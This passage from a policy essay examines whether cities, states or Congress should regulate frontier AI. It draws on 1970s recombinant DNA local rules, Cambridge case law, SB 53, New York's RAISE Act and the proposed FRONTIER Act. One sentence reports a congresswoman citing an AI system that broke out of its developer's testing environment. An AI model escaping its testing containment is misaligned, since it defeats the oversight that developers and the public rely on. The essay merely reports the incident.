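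Cato's better argument is that some products never appear because complying with the rules is too expensive. This loss grows with the number of businesses and uses that a law covers. It is probably small for SB 53, which Brookings estimates binds five to eight companies. It could be large if dozens of cities each required a lab to get a permit and admit an inspector, though it would still depend on how much the rules differed. Many towns around Boston limited this problem for recombinant DNA by sharing a model ordinance.

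Cities also lack people who understand frontier models. Cato makes this point about state governments, and it applies even more to city councils. The federal government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which OpenAI wants Congress to put in charge of testing the most capable models. A city could rely on federal expertise, as Cambridge did when it adopted the NIH guidelines, but only if the federal government published standards detailed enough to copy.

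National experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes apply everywhere. Fredrickson, who had championed common standards, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines should have consulted more specialists in infection. The guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but they barely changed for two and a half years.

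The national security argument combines a case for national rules with a case for light ones. OpenAI told the Trump administration in March 2025 that state laws risked "undermining America's leadership position" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025)). If the worry is that rules will slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up, an equally strict federal rule would slow them just as much. That worry is therefore a reason for light rules at every level of government.

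The other claim is that judging the risk takes secret information about what models can do and what rival countries are building, which a city council will never see. This is more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out every role for lower levels of government. SB 53 lets companies black out material that would endanger national security, and requires them to send summaries of some risk assessments to the state's emergency office in confidence.

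### SB 1047 and the veto

These arguments had their first large test in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take safety measures before training began, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. A new state board would have overseen them. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones.

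Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)). That August, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, not a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that he would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology and the state had a responsibility to lead until Congress acted (West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024)).

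Most of the other prominent critics had different reasons for opposing the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress, who might have been expected to defend their state's authority, wrote that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill would endanger the state's economy for little benefit. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that developers who release their models openly would be liable for what other people did with them. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports both objections, which would apply equally to a federal law with the same text.

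Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model could be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using them for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener about who should regulate. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act (Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*). The veto is therefore weak support for leaving frontier AI to the federal government.

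### How much of a patchwork?

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill that relies on disclosure. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes. RAISE's original terms below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and its final terms come from The Paypers' summary, *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

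| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE as first passed | RAISE from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Those spending $100 million or more on computing | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
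| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation |

The first version of RAISE would have created a real patchwork of state rules. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard California does not use. The final version moved most of the way to California's terms. The main remaining difference in the table is the reporting deadline, and a company can satisfy both states by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

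Illinois has since added a more substantial requirement, an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a company would not breach the other two laws by having this audit done. A patchwork of laws does the most harm when one forbids what another requires, and on these points a company can comply with all three states' laws. The combined duties are a minor cost for companies with revenue above $500 million. Complying with fifty states' laws might be a larger burden, though so far the later laws have borrowed heavily from the first.

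### What the companies want

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025 it asked for preemption of state laws and offered a voluntary arrangement, with a single "front door" to the federal government, instead of a binding standard. By June 2, 2026, it had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism", in which the states agree on safeguards while the federal government builds toward a national standard (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* now supports preemption only once a comprehensive federal framework exists, and only of state laws on "the same frontier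 safety risks".

There is some reason to doubt how firm this is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that is trying to get state AI laws preempted (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Brockman's donations are not company policy, but legislators are likely to pay more attention to them than to a policy paper.

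Anthropic also wants the federal standard first, and has said so more consistently. It supported SB 53. In June 2026, within a week of a draft House bill appearing that would have preempted state laws for three years, it told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, an Anthropic AI bill leaked, and the backlash put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

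The other companies have favored preemption more strongly. Google did not oppose SB 53 but, according to Brookings, stressed the need for preemption to avoid a fragmented set of state rules. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The plan contained no federal standard. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has funded the same super PAC as Brockman. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for rejecting "safetyism, doomerism, and decline" when he vetoed SB 1047, which sounds like an objection to the rules themselves, whichever government made them.

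### Beyond the national border

If spillover is a reason not to leave the rules to a city, it is also a reason not to leave them to a state, or to the United States alone. Fredrickson made part of this argument in 1977, when he reminded the Senate that laboratories in Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan were also using recombinant DNA. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Lehane's plan is also meant to produce a global framework, though one led by the United States.

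Taken strictly, the spillover argument would bar every government from regulating, because none can contain the whole risk. Few people who use it against cities would accept that Congress should do nothing. They need a weaker claim, that a government should be able to reach enough of the risk for its rule to make a difference. California meets that test fairly well, since Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there, and the United States meets it better. Most cities don't meet it, but San Francisco is a difficult case because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. The city could in principle reach more of frontier AI development than most nations can.

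The main reply in favor of local rules is that they can lead to wider ones. The 1970s offer some support. NIH released its guidelines in June 1976 without waiting for an environmental review. Fredrickson recalled that this was partly because dissidents in several communities were threatening to get the research regulated or banned locally. He added that the hearings in Cambridge, Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York then made the effort to extend the guidelines to all research more urgent. That effort produced a federal committee within months but never a statute, so local rules that towns had meant to be temporary stayed in place for decades.

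AI regulation in the United States has so far started with the states. California's law shaped New York's, and OpenAI now wants Congress to build on both. The step from national to international rules may be harder. In 1977 the European Science Foundation recommended that its members follow Britain's recombinant DNA guidelines, which closely resembled the American ones, and no treaty was needed. Countries could copy each other because none expected to gain much from being lax, but the United States and China may expect to gain much from lax AI rules.

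## What the law lets a city do, and the fight over who may regulate

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. If the city's Board of Supervisors ordered a three-month halt to training the most capable AI models while a board of residents studied the danger, the order would closely follow the Cambridge moratorium of July 1976. It would almost certainly be invalid, mainly because of state law rather than federal law.

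### A halt in San Francisco

California's constitution lets a city make police and health rules "within its limits" if they do not conflict with the state's general laws. SB 53 expressly preempts any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if it is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns "their management of catastrophic risk." A city's halt to training because the models might be dangerous fits that description. San Francisco could argue that its charter gives it control of its own municipal affairs, but a court would probably not consider preventing a global catastrophe a municipal affair.

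The clause is narrow, so it doesn't preempt ordinary local rules. A noise limit on backup generators applies to anyone who owns one. Zoning rules concern the use of land, and utility rules concern the load on the grid or the water supply. None of these is specifically about frontier developers or about the mass casualties and billion-dollar losses that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. The clause therefore doesn't affect most local data center moratoriums. But if the supervisors used zoning to exclude only companies that train frontier models, and gave loss of control over AI as their reason, a judge would probably treat the rule as the kind of law that SB 53 preempts.

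San Francisco could still appoint a board of residents to hold hearings and write a report, because neither is a law. The board could not threaten companies with a ban, and SB 53 would give it little information. Developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from public records requests. The statute lets the state share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list cities. In an emergency, however, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could mean the local police. Only the state attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so San Francisco's city attorney could not seek them if the state did nothing.

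Even without SB 53, the rule that a city can regulate only "within its limits" would be a serious problem, because the computers that train frontier models are mostly in other counties and states. San Francisco could perhaps forbid engineers to start a training run from an office in the city, but their colleagues in another city could start it instead.

Texas's 2025 AI law has a broader clause than California's and overrides local rules on the use of AI systems generally. In states without an express clause, the outcome depends on general rules about city power. Illinois's constitution lets Chicago and other home-rule cities legislate alongside the state unless the legislature specifically says otherwise. New York courts strike down a local law that conflicts with state law or regulates a field the legislature meant to keep for itself. Massachusetts also forbids local laws that are inconsistent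 with state law, but one of its precedents is unusually favorable to cities.

### The same halt in Cambridge

No court ruled on the 1976 moratorium, but in 1984 a company fought the city over a different ban. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, had contracts with the Department of Defense to test small quantities of chemical warfare agents at its Cambridge laboratory. The laboratory met all applicable federal and state standards, but it stood within several hundred feet of a residential neighborhood and a busy commercial area.

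In March 1984 the city's health commissioner banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five of the agents until a scientific committee had studied them. The committee concluded that the risk was unacceptable in a densely populated city. A consultant hired by the city declined to say whether the risk was acceptable. Both thought a release was unlikely but possible. In September the commissioner renewed the ban.

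The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The court gave the commissioner very wide discretion. He did not have to hold a hearing or make findings of fact, even though the ban affected only one company. State law let him prohibit activities that "may result" in harm, so he could act before an accident. To overturn the ban, the company had to show that it had no conceivable ground, and if the need for it was "fairly debatable", the court would not substitute its own judgment. Justice Lynch dissented, calling this an "abdication of meaningful judicial review" of unelected officials.

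The court presumed that federal law does not preempt local health rules unless the two clearly conflict. It found that no federal statute required the research to take place in Cambridge, and that Congress had not taken over regulation of the subject as it had with atomic energy. The ban did conflict with the company's Defense Department contracts, but those contracts are not federal law. If they were, the court reasoned, the executive branch could use contracts to avoid local safety rules without permission from Congress.

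A Cambridge health commissioner who wanted to halt AI training could make some use of this precedent. The court's approach is not limited to chemical dangers, since it cited an earlier case in which it had upheld a local ban on painting trucks. Whether frontier AI is dangerous is at least "fairly debatable" when its developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. But the statute protects a city's inhabitants from harmful trades carried on there. Moving the laboratory's work would have protected its neighbors, whom a nerve agent leak would have reached first, but moving an AI training run out of Cambridge would not protect residents from what the model might do after training. The precedent easily covers a data center with dangerous emissions, but a court would have to stretch it considerably to cover those later harms.

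The court's reasons for rejecting preemption also make a city's ban easiest to defend in court when the research can move elsewhere, which is when the ban does least about a risk that crosses borders. The court stressed that the Defense Department "remains free to conduct its research elsewhere", and that nothing suggested Cambridge was uniquely suited to the work. The company warned that other cities might pass similar bans and seriously hinder the department's research. The court called this too hypothetical, since only one other city had considered the problem, and added that the department could always use its military bases. The same warning would be less hypothetical today, with more than 300 local moratoriums on data centers.

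### Interstate commerce

The Dormant Commerce Clause is a constitutional doctrine that limits state and local laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. Laws that discriminate are more likely to be struck down. In *Dean Milk v. Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin city's rule that milk sold there as pasteurized had to come from a plant within five miles of the central square. A halt in San Francisco would instead put the city's own companies at a disadvantage against rivals elsewhere.

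A law that doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce still faces the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A court upholds the law unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." This test gives some legal force to the objection that AI risk spills over city boundaries. If a halt made an AI catastrophe less likely, almost all of the benefit would go to people outside San Francisco, while the delay would affect customers across the country. A judge who counted only the benefits to San Franciscans might find very little to weigh against that burden.

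But the Supreme Court has made such challenges harder to win. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states. The producers lost, and the justices refused to treat a law as nearly always invalid just because its practical effect is to control business in other states. Six justices left the *Pike* balancing test available for such cases, while the other three thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against the costs to farmers.

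Scholars disagree about how much room this leaves for AI rules. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that some state AI laws could be unconstitutional because they impose large costs outside the state for modest benefits inside it. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes had answered a similar argument about websites in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2001), pointing out that state laws often impose costs on outsiders and that this alone doesn't make them unconstitutional. After *Ross* their view looks stronger, at least for rules about products sold within a state. A city order to stop training everywhere would be much easier to challenge in court than a rule about what a company does in its San Francisco office.

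### Is training a model a kind of speech?

Scientists raised the First Amendment during the recombinant DNA controversy too. The law professor John Robertson argued in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1978) that the Constitution protects research because scientists cannot publish results they were never allowed to obtain. But he accepted that governments could regulate hazardous methods, which would allow containment rules like Cambridge's. Those rules restricted how biologists handled organisms, not what they wrote about them.

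AI makes the distinction harder because language models produce text. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output does not express anyone's message, and that treating it as speech could block important safety laws.

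Courts might uphold a halt to training even if Volokh and his colleagues are right, because they are more tolerant of laws that restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to the ideas expressed. A three-month halt for every model above some amount of computing power would have a good chance of qualifying, whereas a rule telling a company which political opinions its model could express would not. But the city would probably have to show that its interest was substantial and that the halt did not restrict much more speech than necessary. That test is harder to meet than "fairly debatable", so courts would not defer to the city as they did to Cambridge in 1985.

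### Washington against the states

Congress could settle most of these questions by passing a statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The moratorium applied to any "State or political subdivision", which includes cities and counties. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had briefly supported a five-year compromise.

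The vote was less of a victory for state authority than the margin suggests. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Sen. Marsha Blackburn herself proposed a bill to write President Trump's executive order on state AI laws into statute, promising "one rulebook" for AI along with protections for children and creators (*Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Her draft of March 2026 would have overridden at least some state laws while keeping some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Blackburn seems to have objected to preemption without federal protections more than to preemption itself.

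Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. It directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds and other grants from states that had them. It also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order doesn't separately address city ordinances.

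The order exempts child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the preemption it wants Congress to enact. The exemptions don't stop the task force from suing over a state law on one of those subjects.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is already invalid, and the commerce argument is not strong after *Ross*. The Justice Department showed that it will take an AI company's side in court when it tried to end the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, but that suit enforces the federal Clean Air Act and does not test a state AI law.

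The funding threat may have more effect, because legislators can back down long before any court rules. But it can also be challenged in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from San Francisco over its immigration policy without authority from Congress.

### The House bills of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would bar any "State or political subdivision thereof" from keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would expire after three years. Generally applicable laws would survive, as would laws on how people use a model after release. San Francisco, for example, could still enforce its zoning code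 but could not halt training.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version and requested incident reports. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned the existing minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum. He had a point, because a state that discovered a new danger in how companies trained their models would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the three-year preemption to end.

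The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill leaves child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government procurement to the states, according to Capitol Releases, and this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. But the narrower preemption would still cover the hypothetical halt in San Francisco. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, no state or political subdivision could impose new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

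The act would also create a federal power to do roughly what Cambridge did. A cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Unlike a city's order, the secretary's could reach a model wherever its developer had an office. But the power requires a present or impending catastrophe, so a secretary could not use it just to take three months to study the question. The Cambridge council acted before anyone knew whether there was a danger.

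In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, defends uniform rules as better than "a fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Her example is a good argument for federal reporting and emergency powers, but not obviously for stopping states from requiring more.

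| Measure | Governments it names | Effect on a city's halt to training | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Cities, counties and local agencies in California | Preempts it | Became law in September 2025 |
| Ten-year moratorium (House, May 2025) | States and political subdivisions | Would have blocked enforcement | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order (December 2025) | States | None directly | The order cannot itself repeal a law |
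| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | States and political subdivisions | Would have barred it for three years | The sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | States and political subdivisions | Would bar it | Referred to committee |

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. A Democratic majority will not necessarily protect local power, since three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are Democrats.

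### What states claim for themselves and deny to their cities

State officials of both parties have fought preemption. In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states signed a letter against it. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress that November (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026), arguing that states can respond to new harms, such as chatbots that endanger children, faster than Congress can. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though he accepted that Congress might.

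Governor Newsom made a related argument when he signed SB 53, defending California's role in shaping AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum records. The same bill took away California cities' power to regulate catastrophic AI risk.

This is legally consistent. The Constitution reserves powers to the states, while cities have only the powers their state gives them, so a state can defend its laws against the federal government and still override its own cities. Doing both is harder to reconcile with the claim that the government closest to the people should be free to protect them, which would apply to San Francisco as much as to California.

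California's best defense is that it replaced any local rules with a state standard, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without setting a federal standard. But the same defense applies to the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state standards with a federal one. Californian officials who oppose the act would do better to argue that its standard is too weak than that preemption is wrong in itself. Texas has a weaker defense because it displaced local rules on the use of AI while placing fairly light duties on private companies.
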